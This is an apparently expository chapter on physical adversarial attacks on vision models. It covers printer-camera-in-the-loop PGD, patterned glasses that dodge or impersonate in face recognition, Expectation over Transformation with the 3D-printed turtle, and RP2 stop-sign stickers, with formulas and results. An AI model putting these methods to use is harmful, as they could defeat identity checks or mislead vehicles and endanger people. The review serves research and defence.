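### Including the printer and camera, 2024

Kurakin and colleagues expected attacks to work better if attackers accounted for the printer and camera while computing the noise. But nobody has an exact formula for what these devices do to a picture, so backpropagation can't pass through them. One solution is to train a network to predict how a picture will look after it is printed and photographed. Jan, Messou and colleagues (2019) did this in *Connecting the Digital and Physical World*, and report that the resulting images outperformed earlier ones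 by a large margin in a test with more than 3,000 photographs.

In November 2024, Xu, Szyller and colleagues (2024), in *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, repeated the 2016 experiment with the real printer and camera as part of the optimisation. If *d(x)* is the photograph that results from printing the file *x*, each step of their attack is

$$x \leftarrow \Pi\Big(x + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\!\big(\nabla_z L(z, y)\big)\Big), \quad \text{where } z = d(x).$$

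The attacker prints the current picture, photographs it and runs the network on the photograph. Backpropagation gives the gradient of the loss with respect to the photograph's pixels, and its sign at each pixel determines whether the attacker raises or lowers the corresponding pixel in the image file. Suppose a pixel with the value 100 in the file comes out as 83 in the photograph. If the gradient there is positive, raising the 83 would increase the loss, so the attacker changes the 100 to 101, prints the picture again and takes another photograph.

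This shortcut is called a straight-through estimator. It calculates the loss from the real photograph, but calculates the gradient as if the printer and camera left the picture unchanged. The size of the gradient will be wrong, but the fast gradient sign method and PGD use only the signs, which should mostly be right because a brighter pixel in the file normally gives a brighter pixel in the photograph. This assumption fails if the photograph isn't properly aligned with the file.

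Xu and colleagues ran untargeted attacks on a ResNet-50 classifier whose weights they knew. They used six ImageNet photographs of different classes, a Canon colour laser printer and a handheld iPhone 13 Pro. All six pictures fitted on one page, with markers that let software cut them out. PGD started from a random point and took 12 steps of one grey level, so each run needed 13 pages. With four noise limits, two methods and a comparison without the photographs in the loop, they printed and photographed 113 pages.

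The table gives the number of photographed pictures, out of six, that the network classified correctly. It recognised five of the six clean ones.

| ε in grey levels | One step, file only | One step, with photographs | PGD, file only | PGD, with photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 8 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 16 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Ordinary PGD fooled the network on all six files at every limit, but the network still recognised two or three of them once they were printed, much as in 2016. When the photographs were included in PGD's optimisation loop, the network misclassified every printed picture at a limit of only 4 grey levels. At a limit of 16, this took five steps. The resulting noise was so closely fitted to the printer and camera that it worked less well on the files themselves. The network correctly classified three of the six files at limits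 of 4 and above, and five at a limit of 2.

This is a clear improvement over the 2016 methods, but the test was very small. Zero accuracy means that the network went from right to wrong on five pictures, and at a limit of 4 levels the advantage over ordinary PGD was three pictures. Xu and colleagues photographed each page once, so they didn't check whether a finished print would fool the network in a second photograph. They used the same printer, phone and page layout to make the noise and to test it. The phone was handheld, so the view varied slightly, and the software's imperfect cropping left white edges on some pictures. An attacker would need the target's weights and a similar printer and camera, and would have to print and photograph a page for every step.

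They also used the method to hide faint noise in a rectangular picture within a street scene, but only in a driving simulator. They tested it on 20 scenes against a detector of vehicles and pedestrians. Noise of up to 8 grey levels lowered the detector's average precision, a combined measure of missed objects and false alarms, from 43.29% to 4.22%. When they left the simulator's rendering out of the calculation, even a pattern of unlimited strength lowered average precision only to 38.73%. They propose combining the method with random transformations to cope with a changing environment, but haven't tested that.

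## Patterned glasses against face recognition, 2016

Someone who wants to mislead a face recognition camera usually controls only their own appearance and can hardly hold a printed photograph in front of the lens. In *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues therefore printed an adversarial pattern on glasses frames. They assumed that the attacker knows the network's structure and weights and has photographs of the wearer.

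They tried both untargeted attacks, which they call dodging, and targeted attacks, which they call impersonation.

### An inconspicuous change instead of an invisible one

Sharif and colleagues first altered the whole face in the image file. Both kinds of attack succeeded every time, with an average change of 1.7 grey levels, but nobody could apply such noise to a real face. Printing and scanning a pattern also introduced an average error of 22.9 levels, more than 13 times the size of the noise.

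The researchers gave up invisibility and looked for a change that wouldn't make people nearby or watching the camera feed suspect an attack. Ordinary-looking glasses don't attract attention, unlike heavy makeup and light-emitting glasses, which can also defeat face recognition systems. A wearer whom the system fails to recognise can plausibly blame a software error. The researchers printed the front of the frames on glossy photo paper with an inkjet printer, for about $0.22, and stuck it to a real pair of glasses.

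The frames had a thick-rimmed style sold as "geek" glasses. They covered about 6.5% of the network's 224-by-224-pixel input image, or about 3,260 pixels. A mask confined the attack to these pixels, so it could recolour the frames but not the face.

In such a small area, the attack needs strong colours. The same researchers showed this in a follow-up, *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives* (2018), by editing glasses with single-colour frames into image files and altering the frames' colours to attack four face recognition networks. When PGD could change each colour value by at most 31 grey levels, impersonation succeeded in only 3% to 13% of attempts. The 2016 method, with no such limit, succeeded in 88% to 100%. PGD also took fewer steps, 100 instead of up to 300, but the limit seems to matter more, because the 2016 method still succeeded in 78% to 100% of attempts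 with 300 steps and a limit of 120 levels.

### One pattern for many photographs

The attacker looks for a pattern *r* that works on a whole set *X* of photographs of the wearer. With *m* for the mask, *t* for the person to impersonate and *L* for the cross-entropy loss, the problem is

$$\min_r \ \sum_{x \in X} L\big((1-m)\odot x + m\odot r,\ t\big) + \kappa_1\, TV(r) + \kappa_2\, NPS(r).$$

For dodging, the attacker replaces the loss for *t* with the negative of the loss for the wearer's own name. The constants κ<sub>1</sub> and κ<sub>2</sub> weight the pattern's smoothness and printability, and the researchers set them to 0.15 and 0.25.

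The first term adds up the loss over 30 to 50 photographs in which the wearer's pose varies slightly, so a pattern that exploits the exact pixels of one photograph lowers only one part of the sum. The method resembles the search for a universal perturbation, except that all the images show the same person. Because real glasses never sit in exactly the same place, the software also moved the frames by up to three pixels and rotated them by up to four degrees at each step.

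The second term, total variation, measures how abruptly the colour changes between neighbouring pixels. If *r*<sub>i,j</sub> is the pixel in row *i* and column *j*, then

$$TV(r) = \sum_{i,j} \sqrt{(r_{i,j}-r_{i+1,j})^2 + (r_{i,j}-r_{i,j+1})^2}.$$

Suppose a grey pixel has the value 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the pixel below it is 0.20 and the one to its right is 0.00, the differences are 0.6 and 0.8, and the pixel adds √(0.36 + 0.64) = 1 to the total variation. If the neighbours are 0.77 and 0.76, it adds only 0.05. Minimising total variation produces patches of gradually changing colour, which look more natural than speckles. They are also more likely to be preserved in a photo, because cameras seldom capture extreme differences between adjacent pixels accurately.

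### The non-printability score

A printer can't produce every colour that a file can store. The third term therefore penalises colours that are far from everything the printer can produce. For a pixel of colour *q* and a set *P* of printable colours, the non-printability score is the product of the distances:

$$NPS(q) = \prod_{p \in P} |q - p| .$$

The pattern's score is the sum of its pixels' scores. Suppose a printer can produce only two colours, whose red, green and blue values are (0.6, 0, 0) for dark red and (0, 0, 0.8) for dark blue. With straight-line distances, four possible pixels score as follows.

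| Colour in the file | Values | Distance from dark red | Distance from dark blue | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark red | 0.6, 0, 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Slightly brighter red | 0.7, 0, 0 | 0.10 | 1.06 | 0.11 |
| Purple halfway between | 0.3, 0, 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Bright yellow | 1, 1, 0 | 1.08 | 1.62 | 1.75 |

The distances are multiplied because a pixel has to match only one printable colour, and a single distance of zero makes the product zero. Adding them would not work, because the printable red and the unprintable purple would both score 1.

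Sharif and colleagues printed a palette covering a fifth of all RGB colours and photographed it to find out which colours their printer could reproduce. The photograph contained at least 10,000 different colours, too many for a quick calculation, so they chose 30 to represent them. The score multiplies a colour's distances from these 30, so it varies widely. If every distance is 0.6, the product is about 0.0000002, and if every distance is 1.1, it is about 17. The published formula therefore mainly discourages extreme colours and hardly penalises an unprintable colour that lies among printable ones.

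Printers also get printable colours slightly wrong. The researchers recorded which colour came out for each colour they requested and corrected the file accordingly. For example, if a red value of 220 printed as 200, they would put 220 in the file wherever the pattern needed 200.

Gradient descent started from frames of a single colour, such as yellow, and ran for up to 300 steps. With about 30 photographs, each step took 53 seconds on a laptop, so computing one pattern could take 4.4 hours.

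### Results in image files

Sharif and colleagues attacked three CNNs. The first, trained by other researchers, recognised 2,622 celebrities but nobody from the laboratory. The team therefore reused most of its layers in two new networks and trained only the last part, with about 40 photographs per person. One recognised ten people (five from the laboratory and five celebrities) with 97.43% accuracy. The other recognised 143 people (three of the authors and 140 celebrities) with 96.75% accuracy.

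When the frames were added digitally to image files, dodging always succeeded, as did impersonation on the two smaller networks. On the 2,622-person network, impersonation succeeded in 91.67% of attempts, which corresponds to 55 of 60. The researchers suggest that with so many people, other people's classes may lie between the attacker's class and the target's.

### Results with printed frames

Three of the authors wore the printed frames in a room without exterior windows. They stood at a fixed distance from the camera, kept a neutral expression, and moved their heads slightly. Each result in the table comes from a session of 30 to 50 photographs. The researchers randomly chose the people to impersonate.

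The last column counts only photographs in which the network gave the target a probability above a threshold, which was 0.85 for the ten-person network and 0.90 for the other. An operator might set such a threshold to keep strangers out. At these thresholds, the networks still accepted about 92% of genuine matches.

| Wearer | Network | Dodging | Target | Impersonation | Above threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
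| Man, 41 | 10 people | 100% | Milla Jovovich | 87.87% | 48.48% |
| Man, 41 | 143 people | 100% | John Malkovich | 100% | 100% |
| Woman, 24 | 10 people | 97.22% | The man, 24 | 88.00% | 75.00% |
| Woman, 24 | 143 people | 100% | Colin Powell | 16.22% | 0% |
| Man, 24 (larger frames) | 10 people | 80.00% | Clive Owen | 16.13% | 0% |
| Man, 24 | 143 people | 100% | Carson Daly | 100% | 100% |

Printed frames were very good at dodging, but their success at impersonation depended on the pair of people. Four impersonations worked at least 87% of the time and two only about 16%. Neither of the two weak impersonations ever passed the threshold, although a 16% success rate might otherwise be enough to fool a system that allows unlimited attempts.

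The normal frames didn't fool the ten-person network in any of the younger man's photographs, so he needed larger ones. He was the only one of the ten who wore glasses in the training photographs, and the researchers suspect that the network had learned to associate glasses with him. The larger frames covered 10% of the picture and were easier to notice. Wei, Yu and Zhao (2026) write in *Face De-Identification* that the small area of glasses led later researchers to try larger patches and stickers, including stickers on hats.

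Some of the dodging could come from the frames covering part of the face. The 2016 paper compares photographs of the wearers with and without the printed frames, but not with ordinary patterned glasses. The follow-up provides part of that comparison. When Sharif and colleagues added non-adversarial patterned glasses to image files, a ten-person network failed to recognise the wearer 7.81% of the time and a 143-person network 26.87% of the time. Random impersonations were much rarer, at 0.79% and below 0.01%, so the impersonation results are better evidence than the dodging results that the pattern itself works.

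### A commercial service

Sharif and colleagues also attacked Face++, a commercial face recognition service whose weights they didn't know. They trained it on the same ten people, and for each picture it returned the three most likely names with confidence scores. They started with 25 randomly coloured pairs of glasses and repeatedly adjusted each one towards its own best version so far and the best in the group. If the target's name wasn't among the three, they first aimed for another person, hoping this would bring the target into the list.

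All four impersonations succeeded in each of three runs, after an average of 25 to 134 queries. This is far fewer than the thousands that attacks on ImageNet networks needed, but the service distinguished only ten people, and the attack could use any colours. The researchers never printed these glasses. They didn't pursue dodging on Face++ because randomly coloured glasses had already dodged recognition for several images.

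### More natural patterns, other poses and other light

The 2016 paper acknowledges that it tested a narrow range of conditions, and that an attacker can't control the lighting around a street camera or the distance to it. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017), which reused the non-printability score for road signs, makes the same criticism. The 2016 paper also didn't test whether people find the glasses inconspicuous.

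For the follow-up, Sharif and colleagues trained a network, the generator, to design the frames. A second network, the discriminator, learned to tell these designs from patterns taken from 8,340 pictures of real glasses, which served as examples of what looks natural. The generator was trained to fool both the discriminator and the face recogniser. The researchers shifted the colours in the real examples to ones their printer could produce.

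To cope with different poses, the researchers photographed each wearer 45 times in 3D-printed glasses with green markers while the wearer moved their head up and down, from side to side and in a circle. Software used the markers to fit the pattern to the glasses in each photograph. They then compared printed glasses from both methods on four networks, using video of the same three people. The table gives the average share of video frames in which the attack worked.

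| Goal | 2016 method | 2018 method |
|---|---|---|
| Dodging, all three wearers | 67% | 97% |
| Dodging, without the younger man | 95% | 99% |
| Impersonation | 31% | 68% |

Almost all the improvement in dodging comes from the man for whom the normal frames had failed in 2016. The 68% impersonation rate overstates the chance of impersonating a given person, because it counts only the final targets. When an impersonation failed, the researchers drew a new target, which happened at least once in 8 of the 12 cases. The comparison of impersonation rates also favours the new method, because the researchers tested both methods on the targets for which the new one had worked.

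A second test varied the light between about 110 and 850 lux, roughly from a dim corridor to a bright shop. The researchers measured how printed colours change with the light and included this in the training. Dodging then worked in 96% of frames and impersonation in 61%. For one wearer, leaving these colour changes out of the training cut dodging from 88% to 40%.

The follow-up made the attack less dependent on stable pose and lighting, but the wearers still stood indoors at a fixed distance, and they kept their heads still in the lighting test. On two of the four networks, each degree the head turned sideways or tilted up or down lowered the odds of success by about 6%, so a 10-degree turn nearly halved them.

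The new patterns also looked more natural. In an online study, 301 participants judged 45% of the new patterns designed for printed frames to be real designs, compared with 34% of the 2016 patterns and 61% of patterns from real glasses. They saw only flat pictures of frames, so the study doesn't measure whether a guard would notice the patterns on a face.

### Other wearers and unknown models

Each pair of the 2016 frames was made for one wearer, and the attacker needed photographs of that person in advance. In the follow-up, Sharif and colleagues also trained generators on photographs of many people and tested the glasses on others. When they trained on 100 people and offered a choice of ten pairs, 92% of the remaining people could dodge one 143-person network and 94% could dodge another. With five people in training and five pairs to choose from, more than half could still dodge recognition.

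Wiyatno and colleagues describe the follow-up as making the glasses independent of the attacker's face, which is true only of the test on image files. The printed glasses still relied on photographs of their wearer. The image-file test also counted a person as able to dodge recognition if any of the ten pairs worked, so a wearer would have to know which pair to put on. *Adversarial Camouflage* (2026) says that physical attacks on face recognition still often require fabrication and special equipment, or optimisation for one identity.

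The follow-up made the least progress on removing the need for the model's weights. *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks and defense* (2026) points out that designers of face recognition systems usually don't publish them. Sharif and colleagues again used the weights, then checked whether successful dodging transferred between two network designs, VGG and OpenFace. Of the video frames that fooled a VGG network, 44% to 52% also fooled an OpenFace network, but only 20% to 28% of the frames that fooled an OpenFace network also fooled a VGG network. They didn't report whether impersonation transferred.

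In black-box attacks, where the attacker lacks the network's weights, knowing its architecture helps much more than knowing its training data, according to *FACESEC*, a framework for testing face recognition systems. *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (2025) describes a printed patch computed from the similarity scores of a stand-in model, without the weights of either that model or the target. Wei and colleagues still consider it a central challenge to transfer attacks to unknown commercial systems without querying them.

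## The dispute over moving cameras and the 3D-printed turtle, 2017

In the 2016 experiments with printed photographs and glasses, the camera stayed at a nearly constant distance from its subject and faced it almost straight on. In a moving car, the camera's distance and angle to an object keep changing. In July 2017, Jiajun Lu and three colleagues at the University of Illinois argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* that this movement makes most physical attacks harmless. A reply appeared within a week, and researchers later used its method to make a plastic turtle that an ImageNet classifier labeled as a rifle.

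### Stop signs from two distances

As a car approaches a stop sign, the sign fills more of the picture and the viewing angle changes. If a sign covers 60 by 60 pixels up close and 20 by 20 from three times as far away, each pixel of the distant view averages about nine pixels of the near one, which weakens fine noise as blurring does. Lu and colleagues therefore expected a perturbation to work only within a small range of distances. A car could use the classification that most of its recent frames agree on and ignore the few misclassified ones.

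They photographed 180 stop signs from a car's passenger window. They cropped 100 of the photographs to the sign and computed noise against YOLO, a widely used object detector. The noise was much stronger than usual, with an ε of 51 grey levels for the fast gradient sign method, and they reported that fainter noise was even less effective. They then printed the clean and altered signs on A4 paper and photographed the prints from 0.5 and 1.5 metres.

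The table gives the share of prints in which YOLO found a stop sign, with the destruction rate in brackets.

| Noise | From 0.5 m | From 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 28% |
| Fast gradient sign | 57% (78%) | 29% (82%) |
| Basic iterative | 29% (32%) | 27% (86%) |
| L-BFGS | 34% (51%) | 33% (93%) |

The destruction rates appear to count only signs whose clean prints YOLO detected from the same distance, 65 at half a metre and 28 at 1.5 metres. On that count, the iterative noise hid 44 of the 65 signs at the shorter distance but only 4 of the 28 at the longer one. This supports the argument, although YOLO missed 72% of the clean prints at 1.5 metres, leaving few signs to hide. Both distances were also short. An A4 sheet is 21 cm wide, so at 1.5 metres it fills about as much of the picture as a large American stop sign, 76 cm wide, does at 5.4 metres.

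The effect of adversarial noise doesn't always weaken with distance. Lu and colleagues also altered 30 signs to fool a traffic sign classifier they had trained. From 0.5 metres, YOLO detected 67% of the clean prints and 47% of those with fast gradient sign noise. From 1.5 metres, it detected 30% and 7%. They attribute this to the noise being coarser, which made it easier to pick up from further away. Because they made the noise for their classifier but tested it on YOLO, the result also depended on how well the attack transferred. The numbers are small too, since the 1.5-metre figures represent nine clean signs and two altered ones.

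For the road test, the researchers fixed larger prints to a real stop sign and drove towards it several times with a camera on the windscreen, recording two frames a second. YOLO rarely mislabelled the altered signs. In one run it mistook a sign for a sports ball in two frames and recognised it in the rest. The researchers attributed the errors to low resolution, not to the noise. They give no detection rates for these drives. They tested the effect of angle only in a small laboratory experiment, where YOLO labelled an altered sign "toilet" from one angle at about 20 cm but labelled it correctly from the others.

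The researchers acknowledged that their attack on YOLO was not ideal, because they tried to change everything the detector outputs, including the coordinates of the boxes, instead of only its confidence in a stop sign. A bigger limitation was that they computed all the noise for a single view, so their tests provide little evidence about noise designed for many views. They ended by asking whether anyone could make such noise. If not, they thought there was a good prospect that adversarial examples would turn out to be "a curiosity with little practical impact".

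### From one view to an average over many

In *Robust adversarial inputs*, a post on OpenAI's website dated 17 July, Athalye (2017) agreed that ordinary adversarial noise is fragile. The post shows a photograph of a cat that Inception-v3 labelled "desktop computer" until the picture was enlarged by 0.2%. On a picture 299 pixels wide, that moves the pixels at the edge by about 0.3 of a pixel.

The accompanying paper by Athalye and colleagues introduced Expectation over Transformation (EOT), which builds the changing view into the attack. An ordinary targeted attack minimises *L(x′, t)*, the loss of the altered picture *x′* for the target label *t*. But in front of a camera, the network never receives *x′* itself. It receives *T(x′)*, where *T* stands for whatever happens on the way, such as a rotation, a change of size or dimmer light. The attacker doesn't know which *T* will occur, but can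 choose a range of likely ones and minimise the average loss over it:

$$\min_{x'} \ \mathbb{E}_{T}\big[L(T(x'),\,t)\big] .$$

The average covers infinitely many transformations, so the attacker can't calculate it exactly. However, the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, and a random sample gives an estimate:

$$\nabla_{x'}\,\mathbb{E}_{T}\big[L(T(x'),t)\big] \approx \frac1n \sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_{x'} L(T_i(x'),\,t) .$$

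Backpropagation has to pass through each transformation as well as the network. This is straightforward for rotation and resizing, because each pixel in the new picture is a weighted sum of pixels in the old one. For a solid object, *x′* is the texture, a flat image that a computer wraps around a 3D model, and *T* includes rendering the model in a particular pose. If a pixel in the rendered view shows a spot on the turtle's shell, backpropagation passes that pixel's sensitivity back to the same spot in the texture.

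The attacker also has to limit the visible change. The first version of the paper used an ordinary ε on the image file. The final version compares the clean and altered pictures after the transformation, because people look at the turtle and not at its texture file. It adds this difference to the loss as a penalty:

$$\min_{x'} \ \mathbb{E}_{T}\Big[L(T(x'),t) + \lambda\,\big\|\mathrm{LAB}(T(x'))-\mathrm{LAB}(T(x))\big\|_2\Big] .$$

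LAB codes colours so that equal distances look about equally different to people, which is not true of red, green and blue values. A larger λ gives the attacker a fainter change but a higher loss.

### One step with three sampled views

Suppose a texture has only four points, and the attacker samples three views. The table gives made-up values for how much the target's loss rises in each view if one point gets one grey level brighter.

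| View | Point 1 | Point 2 | Point 3 | Point 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight ahead | −0.9 | 0.6 | −0.2 | 0.4 |
| From the side | −0.3 | −0.9 | −0.3 | 0.2 |
| From far away | −0.6 | −0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Average | −0.6 | −0.2 | −0.1 | 0.3 |

To lower the loss, an attack on the first view alone would brighten points 1 and 3 and darken points 2 and 4. With EOT, the attacker follows the signs in the last row and also brightens point 2. Without the visibility penalty, a step of one grey level changes the loss as follows:

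| Step computed for | Straight ahead | From the side | From far away | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First view only | −2.1 | +0.1 | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| All three views | −0.9 | −1.7 | −1.0 | −1.2 |

The single-view step makes the attack slightly worse from the side, while the EOT step improves it in all three views. But the EOT step improves the straight-ahead view less than half as much as the single-view step does, so the attacker may need a larger total change to fool the network from that angle. At the next step the attacker draws three new views, which keeps the texture from fitting only the first three. Sharif and colleagues had also averaged over many pictures of a wearer's face, but they used a fixed set of photographs taken from the front.

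A test in the first version of the paper shows why random sampling matters. Athalye and colleagues altered the cat image so that Inception-v3 would label it "oil filter" at any zoom between 1× and 5×, with ε = 0.05, or about 13 grey levels. Ordinary PGD worked only at 1×. When they optimised for the five whole-number zooms, the image worked at those five but failed at other zooms in between. EOT, which drew the zoom at random from the whole range, worked throughout.

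### The turtle and the baseball

For the final version, published in 2018, the team tested EOT on a larger scale against Inception-v3, whose weights they had. They started with 1,000 flat images, each with a random target label. The transformations rotated a picture by up to 22.5 degrees in either direction, scaled it by a factor of 0.9 to 1.4, shifted it within the frame, changed its brightness and added random noise. On average, the network gave the target label to 96.4% of the transformed copies.

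The next test used 200 combinations of a simulated 3D object and a random target. The computer rendered each from 100 random poses, with any rotation, against a plain background. The success rate averaged 83.4% and varied much more between examples than it had for flat images.

The team found large colour errors even in the best commercial 3D printing. The errors differed from print to print, so the team couldn't correct the file in advance, as Sharif and colleagues had done for their glasses. Instead, the team treated the errors as one more random transformation. During optimisation, each colour channel could get up to 30% stronger or weaker, and the whole picture could become half or twice as bright.

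They printed a turtle designed to be classified as "rifle" and a baseball designed to be classified as "espresso", and photographed each 100 times while walking around it and moving it up and down.

| Object | Target label | Another wrong label | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle | 82 | 16 | 2 |
| Baseball | 59 | 31 | 10 |

Many of the other wrong labels were similar to the target. The turtle's second most common label was "revolver", followed by "holster" and "assault rifle", and the baseball was often labeled "coffee" or "bakery". *Fooling Neural Networks in the Physical World with 3D Adversarial Objects* (2017), labsix's own announcement, claims that the network classified the turtle as a rifle "at every viewpoint", which the paper's count of 82 out of 100 doesn't support. labsix also reports that the attack worked against backgrounds that didn't suit the target, such as an underwater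 scene for the rifle.

According to labsix, the classifier consistently labelled a turtle without the altered texture as "turtle", so an unusual viewing angle is unlikely to explain the errors.

### What remained of the objection

The turtle shows that a change of view is not enough to defeat an attack. The proposed majority vote would also fail here, because the most common label over the 100 photographs was rifle for the turtle and espresso for the baseball. Defences that randomly resize or shift each picture before classifying it have the same weakness, because an attacker can include those changes in the average.

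Tests by Athalye and colleagues supported the narrower claim, as ordinary adversarial examples stopped working after small transformations. Universal perturbations were no more robust in preliminary tests, since an attack that works on many pictures does not necessarily work on many views of one picture.

The reply also covered angle much better than distance. In the simulation that produced the turtle, the camera's distance varied only between 2.5 and 3.0 units, a factor of 1.2, while in the stop sign test the longer distance was three times the shorter one. The zoom test covered a factor of five, but it used a single picture of a cat. More recent road sign attacks show a similar imbalance. *The Outline of Deception* reports that printed signs fooled a classifier with known weights almost 80% of the time, and that the success rate stayed about the same across viewing angles but fell with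 distance. The signs were printed on A4 paper, so the distances don't carry over directly to full-size signs.

In *AdvScene*, Yuan and Zhang (2026) measured how distance and angle together affect visible patterns attached to objects. They rebuilt real scenes as 3D computer models from photographs, put a finished pattern into each model and rendered it from many camera positions. Patterns that worked from the view they were made for often failed outside a narrow range of distances and angles. EOT widened that range if its transformations followed the geometry of the scene. They also warn against testing a pattern only by stretching and rotating a flat picture of it. For close views from a steep angle, such a test can give a high success rate even though the real pattern almost never works.

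The two sides had also attacked different kinds of system, since Inception-v3 is a classifier and YOLO is a detector. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) made this distinction central to their October reply, *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*. The turtle had not been tested from a moving car either. *Fooling neural networks w/3D-printed objects*, a news item from MIT CSAIL, where some of the team worked, gives the example of a terrorist altering a bomb to get it past an airport scanner, a scenario it describes as still years away.

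### The price of more views

Athalye and colleagues report that a perturbation generally has to be larger, and so is usually more visible, to work across a wider range of transformations, and that solid objects require larger changes than flat images. They concede that some of their examples are noticeably altered, but count them as adversarial because people can still recognize the object. EOT finds no solution if the limit on visibility is too strict or the range of views is too wide. In an extreme case, no perturbation could survive a transformation that replaces every pixel with a random value.

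The cat pictures from July already showed this. Lu and colleagues thought most people wouldn't notice the slight blurring of the fur in the version made to work at different sizes. When the attack also had to withstand rotation, they thought the changes were so visible that few people would believe the picture was unaltered.

In December, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017) measured the trade-off in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*. They filmed a still face from different distances and angles, took 60 frames from three of the videos and computed one perturbation to hide the face from a face detector in all of them. They then added it digitally to 20 frames from another video. A small perturbation and a large one both hid the face in all 60 original frames. In the 20 new frames, the detector still found the face in 16 with the small perturbation, but in only one with the large perturbation.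 The test used one person's face, but the difference is too large to attribute to chance.

The larger changes were also harder to remove. When Lu and colleagues halved the resolution of altered stop sign pictures and enlarged them again, their detector recovered all ten signs that had noise made for a single picture. With one of the patterns made for many views, it found 8 of 110 signs, up from 1 before the treatment. They suspect, but didn't test, that faint noise works by adding up many tiny effects, as Goodfellow and colleagues had argued in 2014, while a bold pattern works because the network recognises it as a pattern.

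The perturbation covered the turtle's entire surface. The team needed the network's weights, a 3D model of the turtle and a colour 3D printer to make it. Someone using the same attack on a street would have to manufacture a complete object and swap it for the real one. EOT itself doesn't require the attacker to change a whole object, and Brown and colleagues soon used it for a small printed patch.

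## Stickers on a stop sign, 2017, and later tests on commercial cars

An attacker can put stickers on an existing road sign instead of replacing it with a manufactured copy. In 2017, Eykholt and colleagues developed a method for this called Robust Physical Perturbations, or RP2. Their best-known result is a set of black and white stickers that made a classifier label a real stop sign "Speed Limit 45". They designed the stickers to look like graffiti, which most people expect on road signs and ignore.

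The researchers assumed an attacker who has no access to the car's computer but knows the classifier's weights, has photographs of the sign and can put stickers on it. They argued that someone could approximate a car's model by reverse engineering it. They didn't try this, and they left attacks without the weights as an open question.

### Four obstacles and one formula

RP2 addresses four obstacles to a physical attack: the changing view, the background, the limits of the camera and the limits of the printer. With *r* for the perturbation, *m* for the mask, *t* for the target label and *L* for the loss, the attacker solves

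$$\min_r \ \lambda\,\|m\odot r\| + NPS(m\odot r) + \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[L\big(x+T_x(m\odot r),\ t\big)\big].$$

A car's distance and angle to a sign keep changing, as do the light and the weather. The last term therefore averages the loss over many pictures *x* of the sign, much as Expectation over Transformation averages over simulated views. Some of these pictures are real photographs from different distances and angles, because Eykholt and colleagues thought simulation alone could miss subtle physical effects. They added random crops, brightness changes and geometric distortions by computer. The function *T*<sub>x</sub> fits the stickers to each picture. If a photograph shows the sign at half the size and tilted by 10 degrees, *T*<sub>x</sub> shrinks and tilts the stickers to match.

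The attacker can't control what is behind the sign, and the background changes as the car moves. The mask is therefore zero everywhere except on chosen parts of the sign's surface.

The mask also helps with the third obstacle, that a camera may not record a very faint change. The stickers have to be visible, so Eykholt and colleagues shaped the mask like graffiti to make them inconspicuous. As in earlier attacks, a constant, here λ, sets the penalty for a strong change.

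For printing errors, they added the non-printability score that Sharif and colleagues had introduced for their glasses.

### Where to put the stickers

Eykholt and colleagues noticed that the same attack worked better in some places on a sign than in others, so they ran the optimisation twice. In the first run the mask covered the whole sign, and they measured the size of the perturbation by its L1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes. This norm favours a sparse solution, with changes in only a few places. They then put the sticker shapes where the changes were concentrated and ran the optimisation again with the L2 norm.

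A two-pixel example shows why the L1 norm has this effect. Suppose each unit of change lowers the loss by 3 at pixel A and by 1 at pixel B, and the attacker needs to lower it by 6 in total.

| Solution | Change at A | Change at B | L1 | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Both pixels | 1.8 | 0.6 | 2.4 | 1.9 |

For the same effect on the classifier, the L1 norm is smaller if the attacker changes only the more sensitive of two pixels. The L2 norm is smaller if the attacker spreads the change over both, because squaring makes one large change count for more than two small ones. The first run, which uses L1, therefore shows where the classifier is most sensitive, and the second, which uses L2, spreads the change over the whole area that the stickers cover.

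### Fifteen positions and a moving car

The team trained two CNNs as targets for the attack. LISA-CNN distinguishes 17 types of American road sign and was 91% accurate on its test set. GTSRB-CNN, trained on a collection of German road sign images, was 95.7% accurate. The researchers had no German stop sign to put stickers on, so they replaced the German stop signs in the collection with American ones.

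For the stationary tests, the researchers photographed each sign from 15 positions between 5 and 40 feet away (1.5 to 12 metres). They used five angles at 5 feet, from straight ahead to 60 degrees, and only the straight-ahead view from 25 feet on. An attack counted as a success if the classifier gave the target label to the altered sign and the correct label to a clean sign photographed from the same position.

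For the drive-by tests, the researchers fixed a phone to a car and started filming about 250 feet (76 metres) from the sign. They drove towards it on a straight road at up to 20 miles per hour and classified every tenth frame. Using every fifteenth frame instead made no significant difference.

| Change to the sign | Classifier | Target label | Stationary | Video frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poster over the whole stop sign | LISA-CNN | Speed Limit 45 | 100% | 100% |
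| Stickers in the form of graffiti | LISA-CNN | Speed Limit 45 | 66.67% | – |
| Black and white stickers | LISA-CNN | Speed Limit 45 | 100% | 84.8% |
| Black and white stickers | GTSRB-CNN | Speed Limit 80 | 80% | 87.5% |
| Poster of a right-turn sign with a faded arrow | LISA-CNN | Stop | 73.33% | – |

Each position counts for 6.67 percentage points, so the 80% is 12 positions and the 66.67% is 10. The graffiti stickers, which formed the words "love" and "hate", failed at five positions, four of them at 5 feet, and worked at all seven positions at 15 feet or farther. The black and white stickers had their narrowest success at 5 feet and an angle of 45 degrees, where LISA-CNN gave "Speed Limit 45" a confidence of 37% and "Stop" 31%.

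Eykholt and colleagues expected a car to combine the labels from several frames by majority vote. In both drive-by tests, the wrong label would have won that vote. In July, Lu and colleagues had suggested that the same kind of vote was a reason not to worry about physical attacks.

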